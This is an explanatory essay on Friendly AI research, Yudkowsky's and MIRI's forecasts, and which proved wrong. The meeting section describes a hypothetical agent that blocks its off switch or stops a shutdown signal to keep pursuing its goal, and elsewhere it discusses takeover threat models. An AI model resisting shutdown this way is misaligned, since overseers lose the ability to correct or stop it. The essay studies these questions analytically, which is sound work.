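# Is Friendly AI research worthwhile if its forecasts are wrong?

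## What was Friendly AI research meant to do, and what did it predict?

Friendly AI is the early name for highly capable artificial intelligence whose design makes it benefit people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions help humans and do not harm them. "Friendly" describes only the system's behaviour, not its internal workings, and does not require copying the human instinct for friendship. Friendly AI researchers try to work out, before anyone builds such a system, how to make it behave this way and continue to do so as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected them to fail in the long term.

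The research began at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's conference, and the two agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January.

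This literature discusses two levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program handles only one. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) describes humans as having a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across diverse domains. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Older texts often use "AGI" for both, which obscures how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a question that matters a great deal to the argument.

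The name "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" at the end of 2014. MIRI's drafts of a research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported in the forum thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined* (2020). Bensinger recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the word, but Russell told another contributor that he had not coined it. A second thread, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"*, traces the term's spread from a Russell essay of November 2014 to the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, a newsletter and a research forum in 2018, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in 2020. Alignment now means work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This goal differs slightly from that of Friendly AI, since an AI could do exactly what its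 owner intends and still harm everyone else, but much of the research continued under the new name.

### The case in six steps

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had received repeated requests to look at the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained in 2012 why it would not recommend a donation. Holden Karnofsky was then GiveWell's co-executive director, and since he knew of no more concise summary of the institute's views, he wrote out his own understanding of them:

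1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, by which Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way (today's "superintelligence").
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function and will act so as to maximise it.
3. Its intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world to that end, and humans will not be able to stop it.
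4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function fit reasonably well with what humans want. A Friendly one would change the world for the better. An Unfriendly one would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Without great care the utility function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first strong AGI. The theorists could use it to build that AGI themselves or hand it to others.

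A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes by the agent's lights. To choose an action *a*, a maximiser takes each outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies its number by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This sum is the action's expected value, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. If the numbers count only paperclips, an action's other effects don't change its score. An action with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips scores 9, and an action with a 1% chance of making ten thousand scores 100, so the agent takes the second.

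Karnofsky doubted that AGI had to work like this. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. One could fit a utility function to its output, but its operations aren't driven by maximising any single quantity. He called such software a tool. Tool AI computes answers and leaves people to use them, whereas an agent carries out the action it has scored highest.

A critic wrote this summary, but Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post, and the comment from him that Karnofsky printed does not dispute the six steps. A year later, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) made much the same argument. It gave no date for AGI. Unlike Karnofsky's version, it explained why an AI with no malice would still harm people and called for some Friendly AI project to have an advantage over its less careful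 rivals.

Yudkowsky had not always wanted the theory first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." A reader commented that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who kept to the rule was unlikely to finish first. The rule alone doesn't answer this objection. Turning it into a plan requires a view of who else is building AGI, how far along they are and what happens if they succeed.

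### Six kinds of forecast

Many of those views came out more clearly in conversation than in print. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met to argue about MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The 62-page edited transcript (MIRI, 2014) and the written statements together show what the programme expected.

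The case is vaguest about timing. Karnofsky gives only "some chance" to a range of eighty years. In a comment on an Econlib economics blog (2016), Yudkowsky called timelines the hardest part of the subject to forecast and said that nobody else had good knowledge of them either. His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated that useful nuclear energy was fifty years away and then oversaw construction of the first reactor two years later.

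The prediction about the *technical route* mainly concerned what a powerful system becomes after modifying itself, rather than how it starts. Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that the easiest road to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what a safety-minded designer would build. Yudkowsky thought a dangerous system could begin as a disorderly mix of heuristics and later turn itself into something with a utility function. Karnofsky had noticed the importance of this assumption two years earlier, in a call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky pointed out that one had to believe not only in a sudden leap to superintelligence, but also that the leap would take the form of a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn agreed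 that there could be other forms, which the institute's current work did not address, and gave the example of scientists who run as software and quickly build an AGI of their own.

The main expectation about the *builder* was that it would be careless. MIRI worried that a less well-funded project would hack together a sloppy self-improving AI before a careful one finished. There was no settled view on which organisation that might be. On the 2011 call, Amodei suggested that Google or Facebook might come up with insights that changed everyone's picture of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

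The argument depends heavily on the speed of improvement. A fast takeoff (older texts have "hard takeoff" or "foom") is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, too quick for people to correct mistakes. In 2001 Yudkowsky had already said that very rapid improvement past the human level was possible. By 2013 MIRI had described a mechanism in which a sufficiently smart AI reinvests its gains, by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and reaches very high levels of intelligence before the quick gains run out. Yudkowsky also said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation handling the problem if he expected AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on neat charts.

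MIRI's claim about the *difficulty of specifying values* was that even an idealised description of what humans want is long and intricate, and that leaving out part of it can lose nearly everything of value. MIRI compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him. It also imagined an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom, and spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with tiny variations. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that only a tenth of the work was getting right the rule by which an AI arrives at its utility function. The other nine tenths was building the rest of the AI so that the rule still holds after repeated self-modification.

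The last kind of forecast, about the outcome, was extreme in both directions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the benefits of success and the costs of failure could both be arbitrarily large. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". The argument for disaster was that almost any goal gives an AI a use for matter and energy, and people are made of matter. The forecast of disaster depends on the AI pursuing the wrong goals and on nobody being able to stop it, so any doubt about either condition also applies to the forecast.

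The orthogonality thesis, one of MIRI's five theses, holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any set of preferences, including a preference for paperclips. This is a claim about which minds are possible, not a prediction of events, so its truth doesn't depend on which minds people build.

### The plan in October 2013

Yudkowsky opened the meeting by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". The plan was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, raise money to pay them, and hold research workshops. When Steinhardt argued that developers would have their own reasons to get an AI's goals right, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years.

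Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results to an AGI project already on the brink of disaster. The builders would need to have worked with that level of concern "from the ground up". Muehlhauser compared this, imperfectly, to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about how the system behaves. Yudkowsky was strict about any part that lets the system modify itself, because one error there can distort the purpose of everything that follows, but fairly relaxed about components that only form beliefs, because reality corrects wrong beliefs. He thought pieces of an existing AI might be usable in a Friendly one, but doubted that anybody could add Friendliness to a finished system.

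Steinhardt instead saw a sliding scale, in which the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development they can add safety. Amodei asked at what level of a system its overall goals begin to matter. People already disagreed about whether any of this would apply to neural networks.

The technical work was mathematics about how an ideal AI should reason and decide, which MIRI later called highly reliable agent design. For example, one open problem from the meeting concerned an agent whose goal is to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. The stack will be lower if someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to put its hand between the person and the off switch. The task is to describe an agent that still pursues its goal by planning, leaves the switch alone, and keeps that disposition when it rewrites itself. Steinhardt proposed a rule that the agent must always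 shut down when a certain signal arrives. Yudkowsky answered that such an agent would stop the signal from being sent if it could see the person's hand coming, and Steinhardt agreed.

Yudkowsky made only modest claims about how directly such problems bore on a real AI. The best known at the time, the Löbian obstacle, is that a system that reasons by proof has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. He said this problem might never come up in a working design, but he valued it because it was defined clearly enough for other people to start working on it.

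Muehlhauser backed the same work, and he too thought nobody else would do it. But he also expected it to teach MIRI things about strategy that armchair thinking would not, to attract very able people, and to be better received by academics. Some of these reasons could hold even if the guess about how AGI arrives was wrong, which makes it harder to say that the plan depended entirely on Yudkowsky's forecasts.

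Karnofsky accepted that the problem was immensely hard, but concluded that it was too big for Yudkowsky's team and needed to become a field like string theory. He said it might also be better to wait until more advanced AI could help with it.

### Importance, urgency and the plan

Late in the meeting, Karnofsky listed what he saw as the big questions, all of them about the plan: whether friendliness needs to be built in from the ground up, whether it is worth trying to engage academia, and whether MIRI's research agenda is a good one. He had made the same sort of objection in 2012, while calling the reduction of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

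His position makes sense only if one separates three questions that the six-step case combines: whether the goal is important, whether the work is urgent, and whether this plan is good. Each depends on different forecasts. Importance depends mostly on the outcome and on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Urgency depends on the date, the speed of takeoff and how long the theory takes to develop. The merit of MIRI's plan depends heavily on the technical route and on who does the building. A prediction is a necessary forecast for a piece of research if the argument for that research fails without it, and the same prediction can be necessary for one of these conclusions and irrelevant to another. For example, predicting that AGI will arrive fifty years later weakens the case for urgency but does not address whether an Unfriendly AI would be a catastrophe.

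## Which of the forecasts were wrong?

The clearest failures are the forecasts with dates, and most of those are older than the six-step case. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects them along with some more debatable ones. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel, a researcher who also takes the risk seriously, worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate on trust. He gave six examples of what he considered a habit of dramatic overconfidence. He called them cherry-picked, granted that a fuller survey "would surely give a more positive impression", and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

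### Dates

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly. "My own guess would be no later than 2010," he wrote, which turned out to be wrong. He thought deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain, and wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel's understanding is that this race was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which at first planned to build AGI itself.

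Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast was also wrong. He expected the institute's own AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", and that whole range has passed. But he added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding, so it is a weaker example of overconfidence than the dates alone suggest.

Few later forecasts have dates that can be checked yet. Karnofsky's 2012 summary gives some chance of AGI in 20 to 100 years, a range that starts in 2032. A MIRI staff member has recalled that in 2016 and 2017 various colleagues moved their median dates for AGI from later years to between 2030 and 2040. It is too early to judge either forecast. Outside forecasts in 2026 were still later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven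 record of accurate predictions. Both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The early forecasting errors count heavily against the institute's first plan, which was to win a race against nanotechnology, but much less against an argument Karnofsky wrote down a decade later, which used none of the forecast dates.

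### The route and the builder

The institute's early technical work assumed that a few people with the right theory could write an AGI. In 2001 it announced a new programming language, Flare, as a step towards one. By 2005 Yudkowsky was describing a project that would use a successor to his own theory of general intelligence, and he thought the theory would save enough time for a very small team to succeed. Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly read these technical papers. He judged them mainly on whether he knew of any promising later work that built on them, and he knew of none. This evidence is indirect, but fairly strong after most of two decades.

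MIRI was wrong about the route AI developers would take, which turned out to be deep learning. Developers train large neural networks on large amounts of data, and the networks' abilities come from this training instead of from rules a programmer writes. MIRI staff have conceded that Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to be a big deal. He thought some third approach, neither neural networks nor old-fashioned symbolic programming, would reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI staff have also conceded that events falsified another early prediction, that more computing power without deep new insights was unlikely to be the key to AGI.

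The staff member who made the second concession added that the GPT series of language models would have surprised the MIRI of 2017 more than many other paths, though the total amount of progress would not have. He argued that the path of progress is harder to predict than where it ends up. People could know from physics that a probe would one day reach the Moon without knowing what rockets would be able to do in five years. That is reasonable, but forecasters earn no credit for a surprise just because they expected to be surprised. Much of MIRI's advice in 2013 was also about the path, for example whether anyone can add Friendliness late.

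Gwern, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thinks the critics have this backwards because deep learning is close to what Yudkowsky described. Deep learning runs on simple general-purpose designs that take a few dozen lines of code, and small differences in design can make large differences in ability. One design replaces the separate methods of whole subfields. Gwern has a point about simplicity, which also counts against Muehlhauser's 2013 guess that AGI would come from a "kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. But his own list of features includes vastly more computing power, which MIRI's staff say MIRI got wrong.

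The same mistake affected the forecast about who would build AGI. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights. The leading systems have needed huge amounts of computing power and data, which favours rich companies. Amodei's 2011 guess of Google or Facebook looks better now than Tallinn's preference for neuroscientists and start-ups, although OpenAI began as a start-up.

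Yudkowsky also told the 2013 meeting that he expected nobody to be working on AI's goals even thirty years later. This forecast proved wrong within ten years. By 2022 Garfinkel could cite a survey of AI risk researchers from a dozen organisations. Gwern argues that none of those organisations would exist without Yudkowsky. If Gwern is even partly right, the forecast failed partly because Yudkowsky acted on it. The existence of safety researchers doesn't show that the people building AI are careful enough, so it is still unclear whether MIRI was right to expect a careless builder.

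### Speed

Most of Yudkowsky's predictions about the speed of AI progress come from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, usually called the FOOM debate. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, AI would have little effect on the world until a team in a basement found some new insights, combined them with published ones, and wrote a program clever enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion would follow.

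Garfinkel picked out four reasons that Yudkowsky gave for thinking a little code could do so much:

- A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte.
- The brain's basic principles, so far as scientists understand them, don't look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
- Humans do science and chimpanzees do none, and Yudkowsky put the gap down to a small improvement in architecture.
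- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

These reasons support the claim that a short program could in principle be very intelligent, but they don't show how much computing power it would take to find or train that program. Garfinkel's objection is essentially that Yudkowsky treated these as the same question. A human-level system might need fewer than ten million lines of code and still be impossible to build until hardware improves.

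Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what an AI knows rather than how it is built. Hanson was closer to the truth on this. But he also spoke well of CYC, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. He also expected AI to need many separate modules. Neither man described anything much like deep learning.

The most extreme part of the forecast was the size of the jump. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded right only for the final stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a millionfold) on the way to nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thinks the forecast is very likely to fail, and that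 the arguments for it were far too weak in any case. A commenter disagreed with him, still expects highly discontinuous progress, and pointed out that many others in the field do too.

One part of this forecast, that AI would matter little until one small group made a breakthrough, was wrong. AI has made a lot of visible, measurable progress before AGI. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panels about this, the longest task a model could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster gave even odds of eight hours by 2028.

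The claim about fast takeoff is undecided, because it concerns what happens after a system reaches roughly human level. A smooth rise up to that point is some, but not strong, evidence for a smooth rise beyond it, because the self-improvement that MIRI described would only take full effect once AI could do most of the research. Anyone who took "gradual" to mean slow was already wrong, since the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles in well under a year, roughly as the panels expected.

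### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, but they had trouble finding questions that would test their disagreement before takeoff. One of the few they found, in November 2021, was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for high-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, although Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%.

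Christiano scored the bet by how much more probability one man had given to the actual outcome than the other:

- If an AI won gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, which is 1 bit of credit to Yudkowsky.
- If none did: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit to Christiano.

A bit is one doubling, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally could give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. Christiano first wrote this down as a rule but then withdrew the recommendation, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

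Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Only Google had entered, and the organisers certified its result. OpenAI tested its model separately, under the contestants' time limits and without internet access or other tools. According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

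Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI gold unlikely, so the bet shows only that Yudkowsky was less wrong. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. The gold doesn't refute that forecast, because it was won with only five of the six problems solved.

The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would make the second change because a win would suggest that the pace of AI depends on engineering effort rather than on steadily larger models. The actual win fits that reasoning poorly. Axios noted that the two systems were general-purpose models, not specialised theorem provers. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the ability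 was not new. Google had announced in May that an earlier system had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. On this reading, the bet's outcome is better evidence for early transformative AI than for a hard takeoff.

### Forecasters who expected too little

People who expected slower progress have also made wrong forecasts. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters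 by more. Language models scored well above the forecasters' predictions on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

A later panel of experts made the same error. Its median expert predicted that AI's best score on the hard section of a competitive-programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent results that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. If the 2001 forecast of transhuman AI counts against Yudkowsky, these low forecasts count against the people who thought such worries premature, though underestimating a coding score is a smaller error than giving the wrong date for transhuman AI.

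Some forecasts of AI progress were too low and others too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. From the reasons respondents gave, the reviewer suspected that many had ignored the existing trend and relied on a feeling that the test was hard. Staff at the AI Futures Project, a group with a reputation for forecasting very rapid AI development, did well on many of the same questions. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. But in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group reported that its named forecasters did worst on a software-engineering benchmark and a test of AI research skills, where they had expected too much progress.

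For several years, cautious forecasts on such questions have tended to be wrong, which undercuts the idea that caution is the safe default. Still, scoring well on these questions doesn't make somebody right about takeoff or extinction.

### How far to defer

Garfinkel's other examples concern arguments more than events. He says that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and treated his case for AI risk as nearly decisive, although it relied on a fast takeoff that he had not properly established. Garfinkel also cites "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Critics replied that we can infer little or nothing from the theorem about how future AI systems will behave. Garfinkel later said he might drop this example, because commenters had shown him a more favourable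 reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

Garfinkel's last complaint, the weakest of the six, was that Yudkowsky had not learned from the misses, or at least had never said so. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a later dialogue he quoted his own forecast of "nanowar, before 2015" and described his younger self as plainly wrong. One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up a school essay. Garfinkel disagreed, because few teenagers conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it, and because he saw a close resemblance to what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. The failed forecasts remain part of Yudkowsky's record, though disowning them should make a repeat less likely.

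The other common reply was that Garfinkel had left out the successes. Far more people now take the risk seriously than when Yudkowsky started, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered with an analogy. Suppose somebody in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but these stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. The early warning would have been valuable, but its author would probably still have been overconfident.

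He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He later conceded that his examples alone didn't support this, because he had given reasons to trust Yudkowsky less without weighing them against the reasons to trust him more. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic predictions. Despite these criticisms, he thought the risk plausibly deserved more attention than any other. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

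Ngo and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued about whether the exact weight matters. Ngo's example was a funder who thinks there is a 10% chance that the key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right, where Yudkowsky says 90%. Halve the 90% to correct for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

Deferring to this extent only doubles the funder's estimate, and Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in such grants. Shah replied that deferring changes the comparison between causes. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the probability is 50%, it matters in half. Even at 95%, which others in the discussion thought was closer to Yudkowsky's real view, it matters in one future out of twenty.

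Ngo eventually proposed giving each coherent outlook a share of the money and people in proportion to how much one trusts it, instead of adopting other people's probabilities. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that moving from 10% to 20% of the resources is still a large decision. Under this scheme, a bad record reduces Yudkowsky's share, but it would have to be much worse than the one Garfinkel assembled to eliminate that share.

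### What a bad record leaves open

Wrong dates are so common in this field that we can learn little about any one person from them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest.

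Armstrong and colleagues explain this by noting that experts judge well when problems repeat and feedback comes quickly, and that neither is true of forecasting the first AGI. They also distinguish "grind", progress that effort and money produce at a fairly predictable rate, from insight, which is less predictable. Yudkowsky's basement scenario was a forecast of insight. Much of the progress since has come from grind, and forecasters now get yearly feedback from benchmarks, so there is some reason to expect better short-range forecasts than the old record suggests.

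A forecaster's credentials may not help much either. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence included some of the best-qualified people alive. They broke the problem into sensible parts and hoped for significant progress in one summer, but they were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, attacked its optimism in 1965 and was right about a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues think that any reasonable test applied at the time would have favoured the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus. They do give forecasters credit for a good track record, but when the forecaster has no expertise, they suggest ignoring who made the prediction, or imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had written the same words.

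Their most useful distinction for Friendly AI is between kinds of prediction. A timeline predicts when something will happen, a plan predicts that a certain course of action will succeed, and a scenario predicts what will follow if certain conditions hold. The 2001 date was a timeline and the small team with its own theory was a plan, and both failed. But the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity if nobody could stop it is a scenario, and a missed date does not refute it. Nobody has built the system it describes, so the claim is undecided and has to be judged by its premises. People still dispute one of those premises, the forecast that human values would be hard to convey to a machine.

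Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives" makes a closely related prediction, that AI systems of many designs will show certain potentially dangerous behaviours. Armstrong and colleagues found the paper much better as a warning that this could happen than as a claim that it must.

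## Can the goal matter if the forecasts were wrong?

Supporters of Friendly AI research were separating its goal from their forecasts by 2010, before deep learning had upset their expectations about the technical route. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them wrote, someone objected that nobody had convincingly shown a hard takeoff to be inevitable. A commenter replied that this was unnecessary, because research into Friendly AI theory is useful if unfriendly AI might be dangerous, which the commenter thought was easy to show, and urgent if a hard takeoff might happen "with a probability > 2% or so".

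Both conditions are incomplete. A danger makes research useful only if the research can reduce it. Another participant pointed out that the case for urgency also depends on there being no better way to make a hard takeoff go well. The commenter agreed, and wanted one alternative to get more attention, a balance of power in which AIs monitor other AIs for signs of megalomania.

The commenter gave no argument for the 2% threshold. The right threshold depends on how much an early start would help, which the commenter didn't mention. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 2%, and that every hard takeoff ends in disaster unless somebody has prepared for it. If starting now would prevent one such disaster in ten, the work reduces the risk of disaster by 1 in 500. If it would prevent one in a million, the reduction is 1 in 50 million. A donor could reasonably fund the work in the first case but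 not the second, although the chance of a hard takeoff is the same in both.

Estimates in these discussions varied widely. One participant thought a hard first takeoff unlikely but still put the probability at about 10%. Another remembered Robin Hanson's estimate as less than 1%, which would make the work not urgent under the 2% rule. But nobody had derived that rule, so Hanson had no particular reason to accept it.

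*What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post from late 2010, asked the Singularity Institute (SIAI) for the probabilities and the decision procedure that had made Friendly AI its top priority, including a comparison with other risks and the downsides of slowing AI research. One commenter replied that there was no data, so any figures would be order-of-magnitude guesses. The post's author would have accepted a formula into which readers could put their own guesses. Another commenter warned that if the numbers put into a formula are made up, the result is too.

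### Taking a forecast out

The LessWrong commenter in effect removed the claim that a hard takeoff is inevitable and checked what still followed. Doing the same with each of the other forecasts shows which ones the case for Friendly AI research depends on.

We can stop relying on a forecast without asserting its opposite. If we drop "by 2010" from a prediction of superintelligence, we still predict superintelligence, but at an unknown date. If we instead asserted that it will never arrive, there would be no case for Friendly AI research.

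Muehlhauser (2012) stated the institute's position as three claims. First, there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Second, if human-level AI arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Third, an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Removing "before 2100" weakens only the case for urgency. One supporter on LessWrong argued that people would have to solve the problem even if AGI were a thousand years away, and that they should still work as fast as possible because nobody can guarantee that it is far off. But that is a good reason to hurry only if early arrival has some meaningful probability, so the argument still needs a weak forecast about the date. A critic in the same discussion noted that the date also affects priorities, since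 preventing some other catastrophe may have to come first if it is likely to happen before AGI.

Karnofsky thought the institute's work would be relevant only if takeoff were fast. In his conversation with Tallinn, he said he wanted to discuss the chance of a hard takeoff happening as the institute envisaged, and "as it would need to in order to make SIAI's work relevant". The argument is that in a slower takeoff people could build a weak system, see what goes wrong and fix it, as they do with most machines.

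Some supporters denied that a slow takeoff would help much. They argued that nobody can debug an AI without an accurate idea of what it should do, and that even gradual growth could eventually produce AI strong enough to threaten people. Others replied that weak AGIs could serve as test beds for safety techniques, or even help with the research. The second view seems closer to ordinary experience with software, where people often discover what they want from a program by watching it do something else. This only works while people notice the mistakes and can recover from them. Without a fast takeoff, then, there is less need for a complete theory in advance, but there is still a case for starting early on any safety work that would take longer than the takeoff.

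A slower takeoff might not leave people much time either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a scenario that doesn't assume AI improves its own software, and in which computing power soon stops growing and algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly. They still expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If they are right, preparation is urgent even if MIRI's takeoff forecast is wrong, although much of the preparation they have in mind would have little to do with an AI's goals.

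The forecast about the technical route mostly affects the method. A LessWrong commenter compared AI safety to keeping an aircraft stable, where the method depends on how the aircraft generates lift. If fixed-wing aircraft are impossible, there is little point in studying ailerons, and if helicopters are possible, people should be studying tail rotors. Without a forecast of the route, people still need stability but don't know which mechanism to work on. The commenter took this as a reason to learn about possible AIs by experiment.

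### Two critics who accepted the danger

Karnofsky judged the goal separately from the programme two years before he wrote his six-step summary. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In January 2012 he confirmed that he still held both views.

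He gave his reasons in the comments. He valued future generations and thought that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. But he had discussed many proposals for reducing existential risk directly and wasn't convinced that any of them would help humanity survive more than everyday good works do, since those give people more resources and skills for dealing with whatever happens. He also preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because those results can expose mistakes in time to correct them.

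One reader, Nick Beckstead, answered that you don't need an exact probability to act. You may have no idea how likely the copper market is to boom in thirty years and still be confident that the odds are better than one in a thousand. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. His reply is hard to believe if taken literally, because even a badly run project can get lucky. He seems to have meant that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to hypotheses this vague, and shouldn't have to act on them just because the possible benefit is huge. His objection was to the institute's chance of helping, so the danger could still be enormous.

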